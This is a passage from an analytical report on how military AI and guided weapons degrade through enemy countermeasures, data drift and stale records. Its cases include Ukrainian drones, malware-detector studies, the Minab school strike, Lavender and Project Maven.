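The calculation assumes that performance starts to fall as soon as the weapon is in use, but Excalibur seems to have worked well for about a year before it failed. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine typically has only about two weeks at its best before countermeasures appear. If a weapon works fully for two weeks and then fails completely, updating it every week keeps 100% of its performance, every four weeks keeps 50%, and every six months keeps 8%. In this case, updating more often than every two weeks gains nothing, whereas under steady decay every extra update helps a little.

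It also assumes that every update works completely. The JDAM, a kit that uses GPS to turn an ordinary bomb into a guided one, shows how badly this assumption can fail. According to The Washington Post, Ukraine began dropping these bombs in February 2023 and surprised the Russians, but success rates fell within weeks. Some bombs missed by about 20 metres and others by more than a kilometre. The Americans delivered improved guidance in May, Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. The first good fix took about three months to arrive and kept its full effect for perhaps two. Even so, the bombs hit more than 60% of the time for much of the year.

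If each update restores only half of the performance lost since the weapon was new, then at the faster rate of decay, weekly updates keep 61% of the original performance instead of 82%, and updates every four weeks keep 27% instead of 49%. Later countermeasures may also come faster, because the enemy has already built the jammers and trained the crews. An army would then have to shorten its adaptation cycle to maintain the same performance.

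The best schedule also depends on whether engineers can make updates at all. Ukrainian officials complained to the Post about an overly bureaucratic process. An American official replied that solutions had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. In Patt's comparison, Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50% "efficiency", while units that relied on companies for changes struggled to reach 20%. Advocates of fast adaptation would expect a large gap like this, but units with their own programmers probably also have better pilots and equipment, which would explain some of it.

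Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, conclude from Excalibur and similar weapons that an army can keep a technological advantage only if it can update systems rapidly in the field. The same history also supports relying on something the enemy can't easily change. Britain's Storm Shadow missile, for example, uses GPS but also compares the ground below it with a stored map. Jamming satellite signals doesn't affect that comparison, and Ukrainian officials found the missile less vulnerable to jamming.

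### How long a trained model stays fresh

The best evidence about performance decay in models that learn from examples comes from cybersecurity. Criminals change their software to get past detectors, much as an army changes its camouflage, and the records go back many years.

One volume of *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study commissioned by the US Air Force, examined models that detect network break-ins and models that identify malware. It found that distribution shift affects the data for both tasks and can significantly limit how well AI performs them. How easy the shift was to detect depended on the dataset.

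They recommend that every user of such a system run "segmentation tests" on its data. The general idea is to divide old data by date, train a model on an early segment, and test it on later ones. The fall in performance from one segment to the next gives a decay rate. The decay rate in turn gives a shelf life, which is how long the model can stay in use before it needs complete retraining. With a steady half-life, the sum is simple:

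shelf life = h × log₂(p₀ / p_min)

Here p_min is the lowest performance the user will accept. If the user can tolerate losing a fifth of the original performance, the shelf life is about a third of the half-life. That is about three weeks at one of the two Excalibur rates and about four days at the other.

A segmentation test measures how fast past opponents changed, so it gives a good estimate of future decay only if future opponents change at a similar pace. Many armies also have not recently fought the opponent they expect to face, so they have no segments to compare.

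Steier and colleagues also recommend well-known statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares one measurement in old and new data, such as the brightness of a vehicle, by finding the largest gap between the shares of the two samples that fall below any given value:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

The test requires no labels, so an army could run it every night. A large gap shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model is making more mistakes. Like any check on inputs alone, the test also misses concept shift, as when trucks that used to carry flour start carrying rockets.

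They also found that how recent the data are matters as well as how good they are. Retraining therefore can't always restore performance, because if only recent data are useful, there is less to train on. Suppose a model trained on one month of pictures makes 8 percentage points of avoidable errors because it has too few examples, and that these errors fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Suppose also that each month of pictures in the training set, including the first, adds 1 point of error because the enemy keeps changing. The total is then lowest with about two and a half months of data, at about 7.6 points. If the enemy changes four times as fast, the best choice is one month of data, and the error is 12 points. Faster retraining would not remove these errors, because the army has to wait for new pictures to be taken.

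### Twelve years of malicious apps

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, built a large dataset for measuring this kind of decay. It contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and about 37% of them are malware. The researchers trained four standard types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping back the final month of each year for testing. They then tested the same models on later apps without retraining them. The model that scored highest in the original period did as follows:

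| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97 | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–2017 | 59 | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–2025 | 47 | 64% | 1% |

The F1 score combines how much malware a model catches with how often its alarms are right. Nearly all of the decline came from missed malware, while false alarms became slightly rarer. A user who judged the model by its false alarms would have thought it was improving. An army could make the same mistake with an ageing model that detects tanks, because an analyst sees every false alarm but may never hear about a missed tank.

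The decay slowed over time, so no single half-life describes it. The share of malware that the model caught fell from 98% to 49% in roughly two and a half years, then to 36% over about the next five. At that slower rate, another halving would take more than ten years. Presumably some kinds of malware changed quickly and others hardly changed at all. The results also varied widely from year to year, so some years were much better or much worse than the averages.

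The rate also depends on the dataset. On an older collection of apps called API Graph, the same type of model missed 22% of malware at first, 48% a year later, and 45% in the following four years. A decay rate measured on one collection would have poorly predicted decay on the other.

At the initial rate of decay in the newer dataset, yearly retraining that fully restored the model would keep about 87% of its ability to catch malware, and monthly retraining would keep about 99%. If each update works that well, retraining can easily keep up with changes that take years. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests Android malware detectors on apps from the same year as their training data, on apps from other years without retraining, and after retraining on all the data up to that point. It also deliberately alters the inputs to measure whether detectors become easier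 to fool as their training data age.

Earlier studies often overstated how well malware detectors worked. *TESSERACT* (2024) found biases in published studies and tested detectors on about 259,000 Android apps from five years. A common mistake is to shuffle apps from different years before dividing them into training and test sets. The model then trains on some apps that are newer than those it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. An army would make the same mistake if it shuffled pictures from a whole campaign before dividing them. *TESSERACT* also found that suitable periodic tuning could improve performance significantly.

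Models can be retrained on a fixed schedule or only when they show signs of decay. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) sets out to compare both methods against no retraining, using four types of model on 20 tasks. It checks the apps in date order, in batches. Smaller batches can reveal a change sooner but give noisier results.

An army would face the same trade-off. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and analysts can check ten of its answers a day. After 25 checks, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 6 points by chance. After 400 checks, it is typically off by only 1.5 points, but that many checks take 40 days. By then, a weapon decaying at the faster Excalibur rate would have lost about 90% of its performance. A fall that steep would show up within a few days, even in a small batch, but slow decay is harder to notice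 and may go on for months before anyone retrains the model.

These years-long decay rates probably overstate how durable learning systems would be in war. Malware authors are a large, scattered group, and few of them were trying to beat these particular models. An army at war faces one main opponent, which has strong reasons to study whatever is killing its soldiers. Testing is easier for malware authors, though, because they can try their apps against commercial detectors at home, while an army would have to test a disguise on an enemy drone.

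### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Ukraine's AI-guided drones are more relevant to this question, but there is less evidence about them. Most are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap drones of this kind usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and even highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50% of the time.

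Many drone attacks fail near the end. Portable Russian jammers can cut a drone's radio link within about 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Delays of two or three seconds make moving targets harder to hit, since a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, picks a target on the screen and flips a switch. The software tracks the target across video frames and steers the drone into it. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, one program tracks the target while another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. The add-on, a camera and a small computer, costs around $50 to $100. If the drone locks on before it reaches the jammers, the attack can continue without the radio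 link.

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and an attack that used to take eight or nine drones can take one or two. An improvement is easy to believe, because the software removes a known cause of failure. Its size is harder to judge, because the figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell these systems, rather than a published count of missions. Compared with a skilled pilot's success rate of 30 to 50%, the improvement would be a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, far less than the headline figures suggest.

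"Success" is also defined loosely here. Operators expect the drone to land within what they call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily a weak point. Few drones had the technology at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. If commanders saved them for good crews or valuable targets, some of the improvement came from that choice. The study concludes that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

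The 70 to 80% figure can't be used to measure decay, mainly because it is a single estimate with no monthly figures after it. Excalibur also had a success rate of about 70% in its first months. A fair comparison would follow guided and unguided drones on the same part of the front for at least a year, recording who flew them and what they attacked.

Last-mile guidance may decay more slowly than target recognition because the pilot still chooses the target. The software has to follow a patch of the image for a few seconds, which it can probably do whether the vehicle is green, white or covered in branches. Such changes would affect it less than a detector that has to decide whether the vehicle is a tank. This advantage will shrink as developers let software choose the target too, which The Fourth Law plans to do.

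Russia could still respond by jamming drones from farther away, before they lock on. But in open air a jammer needs about eleven times the power to reach 1 km instead of 300 metres, and the extra power makes it easier to find. Smoke, nets and barriers might be cheaper. Retraining could help the software find a target again after smoke briefly hides it, but it wouldn't help the drone get through a net.

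Some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, following a route of more than 1,000 points around Russian air defences. This kind of guidance has a better chance of staying effective because, like that of the Storm Shadow missile, it depends on a landscape that Russia can't easily alter. But the Lyutyi, which is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still relies mainly on a person for its final approach.

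### From combat video to a new model

Ukraine's experience also shows that a change in the fighting can make training data obsolete even when the enemy disguises nothing. In 2022 a group of volunteers, who later became the Defence Ministry's Avengers team, collected video from fixed cameras beside major roads and used it to train models to recognise moving Russian vehicles. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine and the front settled down, the cameras had much less traffic to record and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, in which vehicles appear at different angles and sizes.

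Drones and other sources now send tens of terabytes of data a day into Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map. Several operators can watch the same live video and mark events such as a tank's position or an artillery strike. Software moves the busiest videos ahead of footage of empty fields in the queue. People then have to label the vehicles in selected pictures to make training examples. The ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped, following common rules about details such as resolution and season.

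Labelling every frame of video would be impractical. An hour at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, which would take a person 600 hours to label at 20 seconds each. Labelling one frame in a hundred would cut this to six hours and lose little, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same. But somebody still has to find the few minutes that show a new disguise, and a model that doesn't recognise the disguise may not flag them.

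The Avengers team keeps a separate set of pictures for testing. They show a given Russian tank with different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets, so a model can't pass by remembering its training pictures. This is a sensible test of how a model handles known disguises, but a new disguise requires new pictures for both training and testing.

Approved companies can train their own models on selected pictures inside the ministry's protected system. For example, a drone maker can ask for video that matches its own camera and usual flying height. This avoids one of the delays that Clark and colleagues complained about in the United States, where classification reviews can hold up combat data for weeks.

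The clearest figure on retraining speed comes from Zvook, the network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train a model to recognise it, and then updates all the stations remotely. If Russia introduced a new engine sound every three months, a one-week delay would leave the network unable to recognise the newest one about 8% of the time. Training and testing would lengthen the delay.

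Zvook's week is a good result, but detecting drones by sound is an unusually favourable task. Microphones can record every drone that passes near them, and an engine's sound is hard to change without changing the engine. A camouflaged tank may appear on camera only a few times, and its crew can change the camouflage in an afternoon. An image detector could probably not do much better than a week, unless the enemy uses the same new disguise everywhere at once.

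Analysing live video takes a lot of computing power, so the ministry reserves detailed post-flight analysis for the hardest footage, such as low-resolution pictures from high altitude. The cheap chips on small drones can run only small models, so Ukrainian developers have trained many small models for particular cameras and tasks, which they can retrain quickly. Computing power therefore seems to limit how much the models can do more than how often engineers can update them. Collecting and labelling the right examples seems to delay updates more than computing does.

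Equipment takes longer to change than software. Fitting the ZIR target-recognition kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, because engineers have to adjust each design by hand. The X2 drone, made by the American company Skydio, arrived in Ukraine with a radio that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers cut the link. Retraining the drone's vision software would not have fixed the radio. Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while it developed a successor that could resist jamming. Patt estimated that a radio in Ukraine is useful for about three months before somebody has to reprogram or replace it.

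## What happens when data are withheld, stale or unverified?

Ukraine's Zvook team can train a model on a new weapon within about a week because its microphones keep recording the weapon in flight. Armies often have worse data. The enemy may withhold the important facts, a record may go out of date without anyone noticing, or nobody may check whether the system's last answer was right. Any of these problems can make a system fail even if the enemy never plants a false signal.

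### What Israel knew before 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israeli communities, army bases and a music festival, and killed about 1,200 people. BBC News' *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* describes the first official account of what went wrong, a 19-page report that the Israeli military published in February 2025.

Israel had collected a good deal of information. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas invasion plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", in 2018, but analysts dismissed it as unrealistic. In July 2022 a senior officer ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing came of the order, according to Ynetnews. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas forces had practised the attack. "It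 is no longer a plan only on paper," the sergeant wrote in an email quoted by the American research institute IDA. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

Hamas hid its intentions much better than its plan. DW reports that Hamas considered carrying out the attack in May 2021 and that Israeli military intelligence did not know. In public, Hamas sought a ceasefire. The 7 October attack is therefore not purely an example of withheld data, because the Israeli military's own account says that Hamas also practised deception. But the deception worked by supporting what Israeli officers already believed. According to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), they assumed that Hamas was neither interested in a large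 war nor preparing for one.

This assumption affected how they read the last warnings. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, 45 SIM cards came into use one after another. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, noted that the cards, together with other signs, could point to an attack. But its agents discounted the cards because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). The Shin Bet sent a team south that night, but it was far too small.

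One earlier false alarm is a weak reason to ignore a sign like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an activation comes before every real attack and also happens on one ordinary night a year. Seeing one then multiplies the odds of an attack by 365. An officer who had put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 28, which is high enough to justify alerting the army. An officer who was sure that Hamas did not want a war, and had put the chance at 1 in 10 million, would raise it only to about 1 in 27,000 and could reasonably decide not to alert the army.

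A learned model might not have done better. Its training data would have included years of exercises and SIM cards but no invasion. If an invasion happens once in 20 years, a model that predicts "no invasion" every night is right 99.99% of the time.

Secrecy also distorts the data an army does collect. Suppose Hamas members discuss 90 routine matters and 10 serious ones, and Israeli eavesdroppers can hear 80% of the routine discussions but only 5% of the serious ones. On average, they would record 72 routine discussions and 0.5 serious ones, so serious matters would make up 10% of the discussions but less than 1% of the recordings. Collecting ten times as many recordings in the same way would leave the same bias, so a model trained on them would become more confident but no more accurate.

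There are no grounds, however, for calling 7 October a failure of machine learning. A review committee listed six causes, according to Israel National News, and none was a faulty model. They include a mistaken idea of the threat, neglect of the Jericho Wall plan and bad decisions on the night. The committee also said that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. The Center for Israel Education lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the military's findings, but that phrase could refer to cameras and sensors that don't use machine learning. The military has not published its whole investigation, so software may have played a part that outsiders don't know about.

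The Center also points out that the commission examining how Israel was surprised in the October 1973 war reached several of the same findings. Israel's army had very little computing power then, but it underestimated its enemy and missed the warning signs in much the same way.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Anyone with a recent photograph of the site would have had the information to prevent the disaster. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026).

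Counts of the dead in the Minab strike range from 156 to 182. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, the mission's chair had put the number at more than 168, according to UN News (2026). Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths, a figure repeated in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media.

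The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the two in one compound, and pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A satellite picture from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the yard. The American target record still described the site as a Guard Corps facility.

Iran fenced off the school about ten years before the war, and there is no sign that it did so to mislead anyone, so this looks like natural shift rather than adversarial shift. The change was fairly easy to see. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, mentions walls, a playground and sports markings, which a model would have had a fair chance of detecting in a new picture. Looking up the coordinates in the database could not have revealed the change, because the coordinates were the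 same and only the correct label had changed.

Buildings don't move, so a list of them can look safer than it is. If a share r of sites changes use every year, the chance that a record is still right after t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ

If only 1% of the records become wrong each year, a list of 1,000 targets will contain about 96 wrong ones after ten years. These look the same as the correct ones unless the list also gives the date of the last check.

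### Warnings that people overrode

The American databases did carry such warnings. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed notices that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. A report by China's Xinhua news agency, 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, relays more of CNN's account. It says that two target databases, MIDB and MARS, clearly indicated that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, so the analysts updated the information on missile launchers and aircraft first and had not reached many of the less important sites when the war began.

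That order makes sense if the only concern is the threat to American forces, because a launcher can move within an hour and one that survives can fire back. But it leaves until last the oldest records on fixed sites, which are the most likely to describe a base that has since become something else. If the list had been sorted by the harm a mistake would do, a building beside a fence and a playground would have been much nearer the top.

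These notices worked much like the abstentions in Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which help only if someone then deals with the uncertain cases. In the Minab case, according to CNN, commanders treated the notices as answers.

An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a software tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the record. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why they had kept revalidating the school as a target. One likely answer is that each review started from the same old record. Repeating a review adds no protection if it relies on the same outdated record, just as adding cameras doesn't help against a decoy that fools cameras.

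### How much did AI contribute?

Accounts of the software's part in the strike disagree. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably did not come from new technology and was a common human mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar view from former officers and people who knew about the campaign. They said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software is good at comparing old and new pictures. The school was even included in Iranian business listings.

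Later reports described a larger role for software. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Palantir's Maven system had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced their role.

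Bloomberg described Maven as informing people's decisions and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, likewise believes that AI helped with the targeting but a person made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources also said that military records still listed the school as a Guard Corps facility. If so, Maven could have recommended it while working as designed. The outdated record would have caused the mistake, and the software would have helped put the school on a strike list before anyone rechecked it. This is the most likely explanation, but only the Pentagon's records could confirm it.

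The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

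### A direct hit on the wrong building

The American military normally checks the results of a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to determine what happened and what effect the strike had. Cohen reports that leaders had not ordered this third stage for Minab by early July. An official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what it had learned from interviewing the people involved, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

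The missiles at Minab seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. If the training data for a system that learns from results recorded only whether each strike hit its intended target, Minab would count as a success.

Some leaders may also have preferred not to know. In 2025 a third-stage review by the Defense Intelligence Agency of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. One of CNN's sources said leaders did not want a repeat of this. Analysts who saw what happened have less reason to volunteer bad news, and an engineer who later collects their reports as training data can't tell what bad news they left out.

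An army that strikes a building has trouble finding out what was in it, even when it wants to know. The explosion destroys much of the evidence, and the ruins are usually in enemy territory. After the Kosovo war, NATO could send people to look for wrecks, but its counts were still in dispute a year later.

### How a model learns its users' mistakes

Without verified data, an engineer may use the analysts' decisions instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has 10,000 buildings, 500 of which are military. A model flags 400 buildings, of which 300 are military. Human reviewers check all 400, correctly reject 20, and approve the other 380, including 80 civilian buildings.

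If engineers use these decisions to train and test the next model, a model that copies the reviewers perfectly scores 100%, while one that classifies every building correctly scores only 80%, because it disagrees with the reviewers about 80 of the 400. The engineers would throw away the better model. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reviewers approve the same sort of building every time, so their errors don't cancel out as random ones would.

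Nobody reviews or strikes the 200 military buildings that the first model missed, so no reports about them come in. If the engineers treat every unflagged building as civilian, they train the next model to miss the same military buildings. If they leave the unflagged buildings out, the next model learns only from the kinds of building that the first one flagged.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described it in 2017 using the example of bail. Court records show whether released defendants committed crimes before trial, but not whether jailed defendants would have done so if released. The problem is worse for air strikes, because an army may not reliably learn what was inside even the buildings it bombs.

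### Lavender and the 90 per cent

The best-known reports about a machine-learning targeting system concern Lavender, which Israel's army used in Gaza after 7 October. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said that engineers had trained Lavender on information about known members of the armed groups Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

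According to the officers, the army approved wide use of these names about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand. The staff judged that Lavender was right about a person's link to Hamas in 90% of cases. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such link.

The sample was large enough, since with 400 names chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about three percentage points. It is much less clear what the checkers compared the names with. They could not have asked the people concerned, so they presumably used other intelligence, some of which may have come from the same sources as Lavender's data. One officer who had worked with the engineers told Abraham that the engineers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included civil defence workers. A checker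 who used the term equally loosely would have counted a wrongly listed rescue worker as correctly identified.

The check also covered only names that Lavender had marked, so it could not show how many militants the system missed. The figure applies only to the cut-off score in use at the time. The officers said the number of suspects rose and fell with how strictly the army defined an operative. When a commander asks for more names, lowering the cut-off provides them, but the extra names will usually be less reliable than the first ones.

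Even an accurate figure would soon have gone out of date. Lavender linked people to phones, and the officers said that during the war Gazans often changed phones, lost them, or gave them to a friend or a wife. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of phones change hands every week and nobody updates the links. After eight weeks, 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the phones are still with the same person, so a list that was 90% right at the start would lead to the right person about 60% of the time. People who flee their homes under bombing probably swap phones much more often than they did when the army collected most of its training data.

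An army could discover this by checking who its strikes had killed, but the officers said the army skipped its usual damage assessment for junior suspects to save time. No public evidence shows that it retrained Lavender on names Lavender had already marked. If it did, it had few assessment results to correct the errors with.

The army disputes the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

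This disagreement is partly about words, because a program that scores people can also be described as a tool that organises intelligence for analysts. The more important disagreement is about what the analysts did. The accounts of six unnamed officers can't establish how a whole army behaved, and the army's description of its rules doesn't show whether people followed them. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle most of this second disagreement, but the army has not published them.

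### Can people catch the errors in time?

Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the list would take nearly 6,200 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

Reviewers lacked information as well as time. A reviewer can find only the errors that the available information would reveal. Checking that the target is a man, for example, might reveal that a suspect has given his phone to his wife, but not that he has given it to a male friend. At Minab, Albergotti writes, people would normally have looked over the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. But without comparing new pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the record, and more time with the same file might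 not have helped.

Human review also failed before AI was involved. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed people. Crootof (2026) groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could "speed up that type of error".

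Some critics think the pace itself is now the main problem. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, said that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time to verify targets (MyJoyOnline). Defense One (2026) argues that Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate them. With more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, a single reviewer would have had less than a minute and a half for each. A large staff can share the work, and planners chose many of the targets long before, but CNN's account of analysts who ran out of time to update the list suggests that there were too few reviewers even with that head start.

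Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Leaders wanted more targets, though planners could have used the time saved to look at a recent picture of every target. This roughly fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument that people have more decisions to make when machines make prediction easier. An army that wants more careful checking has to reserve time for it before the software arrives, or the extra targets will take up that time.

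The American military may be unable to find out whether strikes planned with AI go wrong more often than others. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the two error rates, even if investigators examine the strike sites carefully.

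Checking a random sample of the list before the fighting starts would take much less work than carefully reviewing every target. If a tenth of the records are wrong, an analyst who draws 30 at random and compares each with a recent picture has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. That might take a day or two. At Minab, such a check would probably not have found the school itself, but it would have shown that the list was too old to use without checking the rest. Commanders there reportedly had that warning already.

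## Do test results carry over to war?

Checking a sample of a target list shows how good the list is that week, but commanders use a model's test results to predict how it will perform in places where nobody has tried it. Few measurements of military models outside their original conditions are public. Those few show large drops in accuracy, most of which were not caused by enemy action.

### A missile seen from above

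In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experiment with a target recognition program. Engineers had trained it to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. They then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above. The program was correct about 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

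People sometimes describe this as a fall from 90% to 25%, but the 90% was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. The program had performed well in the original conditions, but Simpson gave no score for them, so the size of the fall is unknown. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described an experiment.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change worsened performance. The angle is a likely cause, since a missile on its launcher has a different outline from above than from the side. Testing every combination of old and new conditions would take eight tests instead of two, but the engineers would learn which pictures to collect.

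Simpson was right to worry more about the program's confidence than its errors. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Under the firing rule from Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, a 90% chance of being right justifies firing when the possible harm is up to nine times the possible gain, while a 25% chance justifies it only when the harm is up to a third of the gain. A commander who trusted this program's confidence would accept up to 27 times as much harm as the rule allows.

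Misplaced confidence also keeps a program from abstaining when it should. If the army requires a person to check every answer below 80% confidence, a program that assigns 90% confidence to its mistakes will send almost none of them for checking. Engineers can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with the right answers, but they need right answers from the new conditions. A correction based on images taken at an angle might not help with images taken from directly above.

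Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, blames such failures on training data with too many images taken from one vantage point. An army has plenty of pictures from the usual angles of its drones and satellites, but few from others. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial pictures. This should work fairly well for missing angles, because a computer can turn a model of a known missile in any direction, but it works less well for a disguise that nobody on the project has seen.

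### Maven leaves the desert

Project Maven first went into the field at the end of 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. Its reported accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80% after updates. However, Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

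These accounts can both be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the model marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and bushes. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. A developer could honestly report the 80% figure while the people watching the screen complained about the wrong marks.

The models improved where they had data but failed when the Pentagon moved them elsewhere. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, gives an earlier figure of 70% for Afghanistan. In Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. They also could not tell a working tank from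 one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for checking the results of strikes. The scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the models, but Manson says this took time.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% or less in snow, according to The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the article, adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

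The comparison with soldiers is useful because it shows that even trained people missed about one tank in six. But neither summary gives the soldiers' score in snow, so we can't tell whether snow hurt the software more than the soldiers. Manson says the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline, so the 84% may come from one test rather than a regular comparison.

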